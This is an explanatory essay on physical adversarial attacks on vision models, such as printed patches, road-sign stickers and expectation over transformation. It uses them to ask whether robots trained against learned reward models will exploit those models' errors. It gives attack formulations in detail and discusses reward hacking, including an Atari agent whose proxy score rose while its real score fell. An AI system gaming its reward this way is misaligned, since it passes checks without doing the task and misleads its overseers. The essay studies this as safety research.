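# Physical-world adversarial examples as a model for robots exploiting learned rewards

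## Adversarial inputs, learned rewards and the camera between them

Physical-world adversarial examples are objects, printed patterns or arrangements of things that cause a computer-vision model to give a wrong output when a camera photographs them. Researchers have made them from paper patches, stickers on road signs and 3D-printed toys, largely to learn whether attacks that work on image files also work on physical objects in front of a camera. A similar problem can arise in robotics, where engineers increasingly train robots against a learned reward model, a network that scores camera images of the robot's behaviour. A robot trained this way can raise its score only by moving things, itself included, in front of the camera. If the network scores some failures highly, the robot may learn to fail in those ways. Physical attacks are examples of errors that people have managed to cause through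 a camera, so they are a natural, though perhaps flawed, model for the errors that a robot could learn to cause.

### Small changes to an image

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They trained image classifiers and then looked for small changes to a picture that would alter its label. For a classifier *f*, a picture *x* given as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label *l*, they searched for the smallest change δ such that *f*(*x* + δ) = *l*, with every pixel value still between 0 and 1. For every network and every sample they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. In one set of altered photographs, the classifier labelled every picture "ostrich".

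A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a method that needed less computation. For each pixel value they computed whether raising it would increase or decrease the classifier's error, then moved every value by .007 in the direction that increased the error. That amount matches the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can store. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, correctly labelled the original photograph "panda" but labelled the altered one "gibbon" with high confidence (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*).

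Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a model multiplies each of *n* pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. The effect on the sum therefore grows with the number of values, while the change to each one stays tiny. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 values, so with ε = .007 and weights of size 0.01 (chosen for illustration), the sum moves by about 10.5. With random directions, most of the changes would cancel and the sum would typically move by about 0.03, some 390 times less. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

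This also explains why people rarely come across such inputs by accident. Szegedy and colleagues described them as low-probability "pockets" that optimisation finds easily but random sampling around a picture hardly ever hits. When they added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could barely read them, a classifier still got 51% right. On adversarial versions, with changes about one-sixteenth the size, the classifiers got none right. Researchers are still studying why the pockets exist, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) suggests.

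Wiyatno and colleagues reserve the term "adversarial example" for inputs that still look valid to a human. Printed patches are plainly visible, so physical attacks need a broader definition, in which an adversarial example is an input that a person or a process has made or chosen so that a learned model gives a wrong output. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute the gradients that the panda method needs, while an attacker with black-box access can observe only the model's outputs.

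### A robot that learns from a score

A policy is the trained rule that maps a robot's observations to its next action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximise *V* = E[Σ γ^*k* *r*_*k*], the expected sum of the numerical rewards *r*_*k* over the steps *k*, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In robotics the reward often comes only once, at the end of an attempt (an "episode"). People can label every attempt by hand, which is slow, or engineers can write a formula for the reward, which tends to be brittle.

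A learned reward model replaces both. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the general scheme, in which a user gives feedback, a network learns from it to predict what the user wants, and reinforcement learning trains a policy against the network's predictions. For robots, the network usually starts as a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned such a model on about 45,000 examples, each with a robot video, an instruction and a score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the final state shows no change relevant to the instruction, and 5 means it meets every requirement.

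They then used the model to train a real robot arm to follow the instruction "Pull the drawer out". The arm succeeded in 10% of 20 trials before reinforcement learning and in 80% after 6,000 steps of training on the learned scores. With a human giving the rewards instead, it reached 90%. The difference between 80% and 90% is two trials, too small to rely on, but the gain from 10% is much harder to attribute to chance. That gain matters here because a reward model can be good enough to teach a robot to open a drawer and still give high scores to some attempts that leave the drawer shut.

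### From action to score

In the drawer example, the robot carries out a sequence of actions *a*. These produce a scene *s*, which consists of the arm, the drawer and everything else on the table, in the positions the actions left them. A camera turns the scene into an image *o* = *t*(*s*), where *t* is the transformation (not time) set by the viewing conditions, which include the camera's position, distance and angle, the light, blur and sensor noise. The reward model takes *o* and the instruction and returns the score *r*(*o*). With video, *o* is a short series of images. The score of an attempt is therefore *r*(*t*(*s*(*a*))).

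An attacker who works on image files can change *o* directly, setting every pixel value independently, without involving the scene or the camera. The robot controls only *a*. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, an arm with six joints and at most 70 steps per episode sets about 420 joint values per attempt, plus the gripper, while a single small image has 150,528 values.

The count matters less than the kind of image the actions can produce. The panda attack makes one pixel slightly brighter and the next slightly darker, according to the signs of 150,528 weights, and no gripper movement can do that. When the gripper moves, thousands of neighbouring pixels change together, and if the weights have no pattern that matches the gripper's shape, much of the effect on the sum cancels. But the robot is not limited to changes of .007, and it can cover a quarter of the picture with its forearm.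 Its changes are coarser but larger, and the arithmetic of tiny changes does not settle whether the lost precision or the added size matters more for a given reward model.

People who attack vision systems in the physical world have less control over the image than the file editor but more than the robot. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots, vehicles and similar systems, likewise distinguishes digital attacks, which perturb pixel values, from physical attacks, which manipulate real-world signals such as road signs and flashlights. In the chain, a sticker on a sign changes *s* and a flashlight changes the light in *t*. Both changes then have to pass through the camera, as the robot's actions do. Unlike the robot, the physical attacker has a printer, can choose any colour for any square millimetre of the patch, and often has white-box access,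 which 8 of the 14 physical attacks in the survey's table on visual perception assume.

In that survey the robot is the victim. In reward training the policy takes the attacker's place and the reward model is the target, but nobody has to intend an attack, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent however the score was earned. The policy's access to its target also differs. Standard reinforcement learning uses only the scores of attempts the robot has made, so the policy is in the position of a black-box attacker even when the engineers have every parameter of the reward model. The number of attempts varies widely. The 6,000 steps of the real drawer experiment come to about 86 attempts if each ran to full length. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots against learned visual rewards for 40 rounds of 126 episodes, or 5,040 scored attempts in a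 training run.

### The 2016 warning

The worry that learned rewards have errors of this sort is older than most reward models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists ways a system can earn reward that its designers did not mean to give. One involves rewards that depend on abstract concepts. The paper argues that neural networks will probably have to learn these concepts, and that such networks are vulnerable to adversarial counterexamples. More generally, a learned reward over a high-dimensional space may be exploitable if it takes "pathologically high values along at least one dimension".

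The same list has an entry about cameras. Amodei and colleagues imagined an office-cleaning robot whose reward depends on how few messes it sees, and which therefore closes its eyes. They also thought that in a rich enough physics simulation an agent could probably alter the light waves around it and so distort its own perception. These two cases act on the viewing conditions and leave the mess where it is. And they warned that adversarial counterexamples are only one manifestation of reward hacking, so that a reward model hardened against them would solve part of the problem. (Reward hacking, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines it, means gaining high reward by exploiting the places where a reward function departs from its designer's actual preferences.)

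This worry raises two questions. The first is whether the reward model has adversarial inputs, meaning images *o* for which *r*(*o*) is high although the robot did not do the task. The panda result makes it very likely that any reward model built from the same kinds of network has them, because the attack needs little more than a gradient. The second question is whether a policy can reach them. For that, some sequence of actions must produce a scene that the camera turns into such an image, and training must find that sequence.

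Leike and colleagues stated the second question in 2018. They wrote that an agent in a complex environment might learn to craft adversarial inputs but, unlike the usual attacker, "would not necessarily be free to synthesize any possible input". It would have to bring about the adversarial observations in its environment. They left open how much protection this gives.

Theory helps only a little. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) compares an intended reward with a proxy for it and calls the pair hackable if a change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the intended reward. Over the set of all policies, every nontrivial pair is hackable, and the paper concludes that designers have to limit either the set of policies or the optimisation. The physical limits of a robot's body and surroundings do not by themselves escape this result, because the theorem is already stated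 in terms of what policies can bring about in a given environment. It does not cover whether training would reach a policy that exploits the proxy, or how much of the intended reward would be lost if it did.

An early experiment showed that training can lead an agent to exploit errors in a learned reward model. In this experiment on Atari video games, which Leike and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The score from the reward model kept rising while the real game score plummeted. The agent could change the screen only by playing the game. The reward model received the screen as the game drew it, with no effects from a lens, changing light or sensor noise, so the experiment covers *a*, *s* and *r* in the chain but not *t*. Leike and colleagues also note that learned rewards had worked without such exploitation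 in several simple environments. They attribute the problem to freezing the reward model, which meant that no new feedback could correct the loopholes the agent found.

### Three possible answers

Perhaps the physical world prevents robots from exploiting a learned reward's errors. A perturbation the size of the smallest step an image file can store disappears in sensor noise, the robot cannot paint, and 86 attempts, or even 5,040, are few for a search without gradients. On this view, reward models do have adversarial inputs, but no robot arm can produce them, and the score and the true success rate should rise together throughout training.

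Attackers have fooled vision models through a camera many times. In one case, a classifier took a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle from many angles. If errors that large and stable are common in vision models, a robot might find some of them with its gripper and the objects on the table. We would then expect trained robots to hold odd poses or leave objects in arrangements that mean nothing to a person but still score highly. How likely this is depends largely on whether the attacks worked because such errors are plentiful or because the attackers had printers and could use the model's gradients.

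Policies may also reach a different kind of error, one that needs no strange image. A robot told to open the middle drawer may open the upper one and collect a high score, a wrong-object failure in Luo and colleagues' terms. The image is an ordinary photograph of an open drawer, and a person looking at it sees at once what went wrong. The error lies in how the reward model matches the picture to the instruction, and moving the camera or changing the light would not necessarily remove it.

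A single reward model could have every kind of error, and a filter that stops fine pixel patterns could still let the model reward a robot for opening the wrong drawer. Engineers would still want to know which kind of error they face, because the remedies differ. Scoring each attempt from several camera positions should help against an arrangement that fools the model from one angle, but it should do little when the robot has opened the wrong drawer.

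## Making an attack survive changes of view

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the classifier their altered panda photograph as an image file. A pattern on a real object also has to survive a printer and a camera. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured how many patterns survive both. They altered photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, to fool Inception v3, an image classifier whose parameters they had. They printed clean and altered versions on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, and gave the photographs to the classifier. They did not adapt the patterns to the printer or the camera.

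The one-step method behind the panda image worked almost as well after the altered pictures were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, sixteen times the change in the panda image. The classifier labelled 36.4% of the photographed altered pictures correctly, against 79.8% of the photographed clean ones. Its accuracy on the altered files before printing was 36.3%.

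Finer patterns survived printing and photographing much less often. An iterative attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The strongest that Kurakin and colleagues tried pushes each picture towards the label the classifier considers least likely. Under this attack, the classifier labelled 1.0% of the files correctly but 60.0% of the photographs. They defined a "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly again after a transformation. The rate was 12.5% for the one-step patterns and 72.2% for the iterative ones. When they kept only pictures on which the iterative attack had succeeded with high confidence as a file, the rate rose to 87.5%. They suspected that an iterative search gains its last bit of confidence by fitting exact pixel values, which printing and photographing do not preserve. In separate tests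 on files, changes of brightness and contrast did little harm to the patterns, while blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of the iterative ones.

These viewing conditions were easy for the attack. The photographer pointed the phone roughly straight at the page, and software then used QR codes in the page's corners to warp each picture back into a flat square. This removed most of the remaining variation in angle and distance before the classifier received the picture. Wiyatno and colleagues therefore judged that the printouts seem to work only in limited settings, with small variations in light, distance and angle.

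*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the test with six printed images and 113 phone photographs. Patterns computed without allowing for printing distortion did worse than in the earlier test. The distortion destroyed them, and the classifier labelled the images correctly. When the attack allowed for the distortion, accuracy fell to zero in many cases, with changes capped at between 2 and 16 steps. The two results need not conflict, because six images are few and the printers and phones differed. The later result suggests that a faint pattern can survive being photographed if its maker plans for the camera.

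### Zooming, cropping and driving past

The next doubt was whether an attack would survive a change of viewpoint. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, had already found that cropping an adversarial image undoes most of the damage. They computed the smallest perturbation that would push the true label out of the five best guesses of AlexNet, an early image classifier. This cut its top-five accuracy from 78% to 0.5%. When they cropped each altered picture to the object and enlarged the crop to the network's input size, accuracy returned to 78%. Two other networks recovered almost as well.

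Their explanation uses the same linear approximation as the panda example. Near a picture *x*, the score for a label is roughly a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights *w*, so after a crop *T* the score of the altered picture splits into two parts, *w*·*T*(*x*) and *w*·*T*(δ). The first part hardly changes when the object shifts or grows, because the network has learned from objects at many positions and sizes. The perturbation δ doesn't resemble any object the network has learned from, and training hasn't made its effect stable under the same changes. After the crop, its pixels no longer line up with the weights they were matched to, so the second part shrinks.

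An attacker can anticipate a particular crop. Luo, Boix and colleagues computed perturbations for the cropped object, which reduced AlexNet's accuracy to 2%. A slightly different crop, shifted so that 12% of it was background, brought accuracy back to 77%. This test favoured the defence because it used the smallest perturbations that change a label, which leave the picture barely misclassified, so almost any disturbance can restore the correct label. With perturbations of a fixed size, still barely visible, cropping recovered 30 to 40 points of accuracy. To work despite the crop, the perturbations had to be 5 to 8 times their original size.

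Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested whether attacks on road signs survive changes of view. Their main target was YOLO, an object detector, which has to find an object as well as name it. They altered photographs of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres the detector found 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered by an iterative attack. At 1.5 metres it found 28% and 27% respectively, so the attack had almost no effect. They then attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely got an altered sign wrong. In one run it labelled a sign "sports ball" for two frames and was right in the rest. They argued that a car taking a majority vote over successive frames would notice the sign in time.

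One row of their results was an exception. Patterns computed with the one-step method against a road-sign classifier became more effective with distance, cutting recognition from 67% to 47% at half a metre and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the patterns being coarser, so that a camera could still resolve them from further away. The distance at which a pattern worked best therefore depended on how fine it was.

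*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), a later study that tested attacks on an actual car, reports that results like these led some researchers to regard physical attacks as infeasible and no threat. Lu and colleagues were more cautious than their title suggests. They asked whether anyone could construct examples that are "adversarial for many or most viewing conditions", and expected adversarial examples to be no more than a curiosity if nobody could. Their own experiments could not settle this, because they made every pattern from a single image without accounting for other distances or angles. The failure of such a pattern at a new distance is little evidence that a pattern designed for both distances would fail too.

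### Averaging over views

Athalye (2017) answered within a week or so in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post on OpenAI's website. He first confirmed the problem. He had altered a photograph of a cat so that Inception v3 labelled it "desktop computer", but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 brought back "tabby cat". He then presented altered cat pictures that kept their wrong label at every zoom level he had chosen. Athalye and Sutskever (2017) described the method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* and named it expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye and other co-authors published a longer version under the same title in 2018.

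The starting point is the ordinary attack on one image. Let *x* be the original picture, *x̂* the altered one and *ŷ* the label that the attacker wants. The attacker solves

maximise log *P*(*ŷ* | *x̂*), subject to |*x̂*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*,

where *P*(*ŷ* | *x̂*) is the probability that the classifier assigns to *ŷ*. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves *x̂* a small step in the direction that raises the objective and then clips every value back into the permitted range. Only one image appears in this problem, so any pattern that works on exactly that grid of pixels will do.

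EOT adds a probability distribution *T* over transformations. One draw *t* from *T* might enlarge the picture by 1.3, turn it by 10 degrees, darken it a little and add some noise. In the notation used above for the robot, *t* is again the step from what lies in front of the camera to the image that the model receives. The attacker now maximises the average over all these draws:

maximise E[log *P*(*ŷ* | *t*(*x̂*))], with *t* drawn from *T*.

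The logarithm helps here by heavily penalizing a picture that fails in any one view. Suppose one altered picture gives the wanted label a probability of 0.99 in two views and 0.01 in a third, while another gives it 0.6 in all three. The first has the higher average probability, 0.66, but its average logarithm is −1.54, against −0.51 for the second, so the second scores higher under EOT.

The limit on the size of the change also needs some thought. In the 2017 version Athalye and Sutskever kept the cap of ε on each pixel value. For an object this is awkward, because an onlooker sees the object from some viewpoint and never sees the texture file. The 2018 version therefore measures the difference after the transformation, between *t*(*x̂*) and *t*(*x*), and subtracts it as a penalty:

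maximise E[log *P*(*ŷ* | *t*(*x̂*)) − λ·*d*(*t*(*x̂*), *t*(*x*))].

The distance *d* uses LAB, a colour coordinate system designed so that equal distances look about equally different to people. The number λ sets the penalty for visible changes. Increasing λ makes the object look more normal but the attack somewhat less successful.

The attacker can't compute the average exactly, because *T* contains infinitely many transformations. But the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) explains when applying EOT to classifiers that randomly transform their input. So at each step the attacker draws a new sample of transformations, differentiates through both the classifier and each transformation, and uses the average of the resulting gradients to update *x̂*. For 3D objects, Athalye and colleagues used 40 poses at a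 time.

The estimate is right on average but noisy, as *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) notes about the same calculation. More draws per step make the attack stronger, up to a point. *DRIFT* (2025) tested attacks on a randomised defence with 5, 10 and 20 draws. With pixel changes limited to 1/255, going from 5 to 20 draws lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.8 points, but only 1.1 of those points came from the increase from 10 to 20. With a limit of 8/255, the increase from 10 to 20 draws still lowered accuracy by 6.3 points.

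To attack a solid object the attacker alters its texture, the coloured image that a 3D-graphics program wraps round the shape. Let *x* now be that texture as a list of colour values. For a fixed pose, Athalye and colleagues write the rendered picture as

*t*(*x*) = *M*·*x* + *b*.

Each row of the matrix *M* corresponds to one pixel of the picture and gives the weights of the texture points that appear there. The vector *b* holds the background. Turning the turtle changes *M* but not *x*. Because the formula is linear in *x*, the attacker can compute how each picture pixel should change and multiply by the transpose of *M* to find how each texture point should change. Points on the far side of the object have only zeros in their columns of *M*, so a pose that hides them contributes nothing to their gradient. Over many poses, every part of the surface receives updates.

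Athalye and Sutskever compared EOT with two simpler attacks, each meant to get a picture of a cat labelled "oil filter" at zoom levels from 1 to 5. The ordinary attack worked only at a zoom of 1. The second attack optimised one pattern for zoom levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 together, and it worked at those levels but failed at other points between them. EOT optimised the pattern over the whole continuous range and worked throughout it. The second attack's failure shows that an exploit can work at every view someone checked and still fail at slightly different ones.

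### A turtle and a baseball

The 2018 version tested the method at three levels of difficulty, each with its own *T*.

| | Flat images | Simulated 3D objects | Printed 3D objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size in the frame | scale 0.9 to 1.4 | camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 | camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | up to 22.5° either way | any | any |
| Position | anywhere in the frame | small shifts | small shifts |
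| Background | unchanged | any of a range of plain colours | any of a range of plain colours |
| Brightness | added, up to 0.05 either way | unchanged | added, up to 0.15 either way; multiplied by 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Colour error | none | none | each colour channel shifted by up to 0.15 and multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Sensor noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 | none | 0 to 0.1 |

Athalye and colleagues first altered 1,000 flat images, each towards a wrong label chosen in advance, and then tested them under new transformations drawn from the same *T*. They call the share of draws in which the classifier outputs the chosen label the "adversariality" of an image, which is the attack success rate for that image. It averaged 96.4% for the flat images and 83.4% for 200 simulated 3D cases, with 100 sampled views of each. One would expect a lower figure in the 3D test because it allows any rotation,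 so the object may be shown from behind or below. The two tests also use different pictures and shapes, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the extra rotation lowers the success rate.

For the third test, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with surface patterns computed to make a classifier label them "rifle" and "espresso". They took 100 photographs of each while walking round it and moving it up and down. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and the baseball "espresso" in 59. In most of the others it still did not recognise the object, and it often gave a label close to the intended one, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle and "coffee" for the ball. The group's online announcement, labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), overstates these results by claiming success at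 every viewpoint.

Some of the difference from simulation probably comes from the printer, which got the colours visibly wrong even though it was a good commercial machine. Athalye and colleagues included a range of colour errors in *T* instead of calibrating the printer, so that the optimisation would find a pattern that tolerated those errors. They handled lighting in the same crude way, and the classifier gave the turtle the same wrong label in three photographs taken under very different light. The sample was only two printed objects and the photographers chose the views, so 82% and 59% are not reliable estimates for objects in general, but they are enough to refute the claim that a change of view always corrects the classifier.

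The modelled camera distance, however, ran only from 2.5 to 3.0, so the object's apparent size varied by about a fifth. The turtle is therefore strong evidence about changes in angle and light but weak evidence about changes in distance, which had caused the patterns of Lu and colleagues to fail.

In October 2017 the same four authors had offered a reason to doubt that such objects could exist, at least for detectors, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. An accurate classifier makes few mistakes on ordinary pictures, so its errors must occupy a tiny part of the space of images. If an object fools it across a range of distances and along two viewing angles, then moving the camera through those three dimensions traces out a three-dimensional sheet of images, all of which must lie inside that tiny region. It is unclear why a network's errors would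 line up with the way a camera moves. Lu and colleagues considered one explanation, that training on many views of each object gives the errors this structure too, but thought it unproven. They noted that cropping might explain earlier successes in fooling classifiers, since a tightly cropped sign changes little in size or slant.

The turtle shows that an object can fool one classifier over a wide range of rotations, but it gives less evidence about why. Luo, Boix and colleagues had found that a network's tolerance for moved objects does not extend to ordinary perturbations, which fits the cat that was classified correctly again after a zoom of 1.002. EOT searches for the exceptional perturbations that do survive such changes. The near misses "holster" and "revolver" hint that these patterns contain something the network associates with guns, although nobody has shown this directly. In December,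 three of the four sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that they had also made physical objects that fooled two standard detectors, but that they needed large perturbations to do it.

### The price of robustness

Robust attacks often use large perturbations, and a small example shows why. Suppose an attacker can make each of four squares on a surface one unit lighter (+) or darker (−), and three cameras photograph the result. The pattern that pushes the classifier furthest towards the wrong label is + + + − in view A, + + − + in view B and + − + + in view C. Each square that matches a view's pattern moves the classifier one point towards the wrong label in that view, and each square that doesn't match moves it one point away.

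| Pattern | Push in view A | Push in view B | Push in view C |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + −, tuned to view A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| + + + +, a compromise | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If a push of 2 is enough to change the label, the tuned pattern fools the classifier in only one of the three views. The compromise fools it in all three, although it is only half as strong as the tuned pattern is in its best view. An attacker who averages over the three views will choose the compromise, and no pattern with one-unit changes can do better in all of them at once. If the label changes only at a push of 4, the tuned pattern still works in view A, but the compromise fails in every view. To make it work in all three, the attacker has to double the size of the perturbation, changing every square by two units instead of one.

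An attack that must work from more views needs larger changes. If the classifier's preferences in 100 views were unrelated, the best single pattern would push the classifier only about 8% as far in each view as a pattern tuned to that view alone, so the attacker would need changes about 12 times as large. Real views are more alike than that, since a turn of one degree moves most of the texture by less than a pixel, so the changes can be smaller. Athalye and colleagues point out that no pattern can survive a *T* that replaces every pixel value with a random one. They say EOT can fail because the limit on the perturbation is too tight or because the distribution is too wide. The two are linked, since a wider distribution requires a larger perturbation.

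Lu and colleagues compared two cat pictures from OpenAI's post. The one that kept its wrong label at different sizes had slightly blurred fur, which they thought most people would miss, while the one that had to keep it under changes of both size and orientation had obvious artefacts.

Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, optimised adversarial patches over rotations up to a maximum angle, widened that maximum in steps of 36 degrees, and tested every patch at every angle. Widening the range lowered a patch's best success rate but raised its average over all angles. Their tentative explanation resembles the four squares: different parts of the patch compete at particular angles, and averaging produces a patch that works passably at all of them. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports the same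 conflict during optimisation, where gradients from different camera angles can point in opposite directions on the same piece of texture and cancel. Its method first handles the views in which the attack is doing worst, and removes the overlap between their gradients and the rest.

### What the attacker has to have

EOT needs gradients through both the classifier and the transformation. The formula *M*·*x* + *b* makes the transformation easy to differentiate. When a simulator provides no gradients, attackers have to build a substitute. *Beyond the Patch* (2026), for example, attacks robot policies using a second, differentiable renderer. *Tex3D* (2026) attacks robots that act on camera images and written instructions. On one set of simulated tasks, a robot policy called OpenVLA failed 15.6% of the time with normal objects, 24.6% with random noise on their surfaces, and 95.8% with optimised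 textures. The surface an attacker can reach matters, but most of the increase in failures came from optimising the pattern on it.

The attacker also has to guess *T* before making the object, and can't control where the camera will be. Fendley and colleagues found that patches work much worse when the test conditions differ from those used in the optimisation. Patches optimised at large sizes kept more of their effect when small than patches optimised at small sizes did when large, and placing patches at random positions in the image barely weakened them. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023) notes that the choice of transformations affects how robust a patch is, and that no algorithm finds the best combination for a given scene. The guess is harder if the camera is on a robot, because the texture changes how the robot moves and therefore what its camera sees next.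 *Beyond the Patch* handles this by running the robot for short stretches during the optimisation and using the resulting views as *T*.

A robot trained against a reward model does not have to guess which views to average over, because its scores come from its own camera in the conditions where it works. The expected reward it learns from already includes that average. However, it has no gradients of the reward model, and it lacks the free choice of texture that EOT relies on. In *M*·*x* + *b*, the attacker picks every value of *x*, while *M* and *b* depend on the circumstances. A gripper that turns a mug or slides it across the table changes *M*, and it changes *b* if it rearranges whatever stands behind the mug. The texture *x* stays as the factory made it, so the robot has to look for the reward model's errors among poses and arrangements of surfaces that were not designed to fool a model.

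## Where printed patches and altered signs work, and where they fail

A success rate such as the turtle's 82% is the share of tested viewing conditions in which the attack works, so it depends on where the testers put the camera. If they had taken half of their pictures from across a street, the figure would probably have been lower. The attack's working range, meaning the set of all viewing conditions under which it succeeds, is more informative. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) defines this range formally and calls it the "operational envelope". It is the set of all θ for which *S*(θ) = 1, where θ is one viewing condition, such as a camera 2 metres away and 30 degrees to the side, and *S*(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds there and 0 if it fails.

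Two attacks with the same success rate can have very different ranges. One may work in half the frames at every distance, while another works in every frame up to 10 metres and in none beyond. Early papers on physical attacks mostly reported a success rate and a rough description of where the camera had been.

### Glasses, a toaster and a stop sign

In 2016 Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, used printed eyeglass frames to fool face-recognition networks. They had white-box access to the networks and had retrained two of them to recognise the three researchers who would wear the frames. One of the two could recognise 10 people and the other 143, and both identified the right person in about 97% of test photographs. The frames were designed either for "dodging", where the network mistakes the wearer for anyone else, or for "impersonation", where it mistakes the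 wearer for one particular person. All three wearers dodged recognition at least 80% of the time. Impersonation success rates varied more. A man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts and a woman passed as a man in 88%, but another man passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%.

These figures cover a small part of the range of possible conditions. Sharif and colleagues pointed out that an attacker controls only his or her own appearance, while light, pose and distance also affect the picture. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, later judged that all three had varied little in the eyeglass tests. The face-recognition software also made the wearers' task easier by aligning each face to a standard position, much as Kurakin and colleagues had used QR codes to straighten their printed pages.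 Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) report in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* that a later design of theirs is more robust.

The eyeglass work also introduced a printability penalty. An optimiser that is free to choose any colour a screen can show may choose colours that no printer can make, and the attack may then fail on paper. Sharif and colleagues therefore added a term to the objective that grows as the pattern's colours move away from printable ones. In the form that Eykholt and colleagues give, the non-printability score is

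NPS = Σ_*c* Π_*q* |*c* − *q*|,

where *c* runs over the colours in the pattern and *q* over the colours the printer can produce. If a colour is printable, one factor in its product is zero and it adds nothing to the score. Suppose, to keep it simple, that a printer can make only three greys, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. A pattern that needs 0.5 has a penalty of 0. One that needs 0.3 has 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.024, and one that needs pure white has 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. The optimiser then has to trade some of its power over the classifier for colours that will come out right. Athalye and colleagues dealt with the same problem differently, by including random colour errors among the conditions their turtle had to survive.

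Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, did not try to hide their attack. Earlier attackers had changed a whole picture slightly or altered the surface of one object. Brown and colleagues instead let a small region take any appearance at all and left the rest of the picture alone. They used a variant of EOT that averages over scenes and positions as well as viewing conditions:

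maximise E[log *P*(*ŷ* | *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*))].

Here *A* pastes the patch *p* into a picture *x* at position *l* after a transformation *t*, such as a rotation or a change of size, and *ŷ* is the label the attacker wants. The average runs over many pictures, so the attacker doesn't need to know where anyone will put the patch. Brown and colleagues noted that people could share such a patch online for others to print. When they put a printed sticker on a table, the classifier labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. Wiyatno and colleagues report that the patch fooled several ImageNet classifiers in white-box and black-box tests.

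The 99% is the classifier's confidence in one photograph, so it doesn't measure how far the camera could have moved before the patch stopped working. The demonstration is more useful as evidence of how a patch affects the classification of everything around it. An ImageNet classifier gives one label to a picture that may contain several objects, and Brown and colleagues found that a patch makes it ignore the others. A learned reward model also reduces a whole picture to one number, so a conspicuous region might dominate its score, though a model that also reads an instruction may be more likely to use the rest of the picture.

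A patch gives up concealment for strength. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) describe this as part of a trilemma in which attackers want an attack that works, that people do not notice and that survives changes of model and scene, but existing methods usually compromise between the three. They explain that physical attacks need larger changes than digital ones because a sensor must detect them. A robot in reward training does not need to be inconspicuous unless somebody is watching, so it has one fewer constraint than most attackers in their survey.

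Eykholt and colleagues chose road signs because the distance and angle between a sign and a car's camera keep changing. To sample viewing conditions, they combined artificially altered images with photographs of real signs at various distances and angles and in different light, because they thought artificial changes alone would miss some physical effects. They confined the pattern to the surface of the sign, since an attacker can't control the background, and shaped it to resemble graffiti. They tested the altered sign first by photographing it from fixed combinations of distance and angle, then by filming it from a car driving towards it.

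Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made the classifier give the attackers' chosen label in 100% of the stationary images and 84.8% of the video frames. In one example that label was "Speed Limit 45". Stickers made for a second classifier worked in 80% of the stationary conditions and 87.5% of the frames. A full-size poster that covered the whole sign fooled the first classifier in every stationary and drive-by test. Eykholt and colleagues also used a single sticker to make Inception v3, the network Kurakin and colleagues had attacked, label a microwave "phone".

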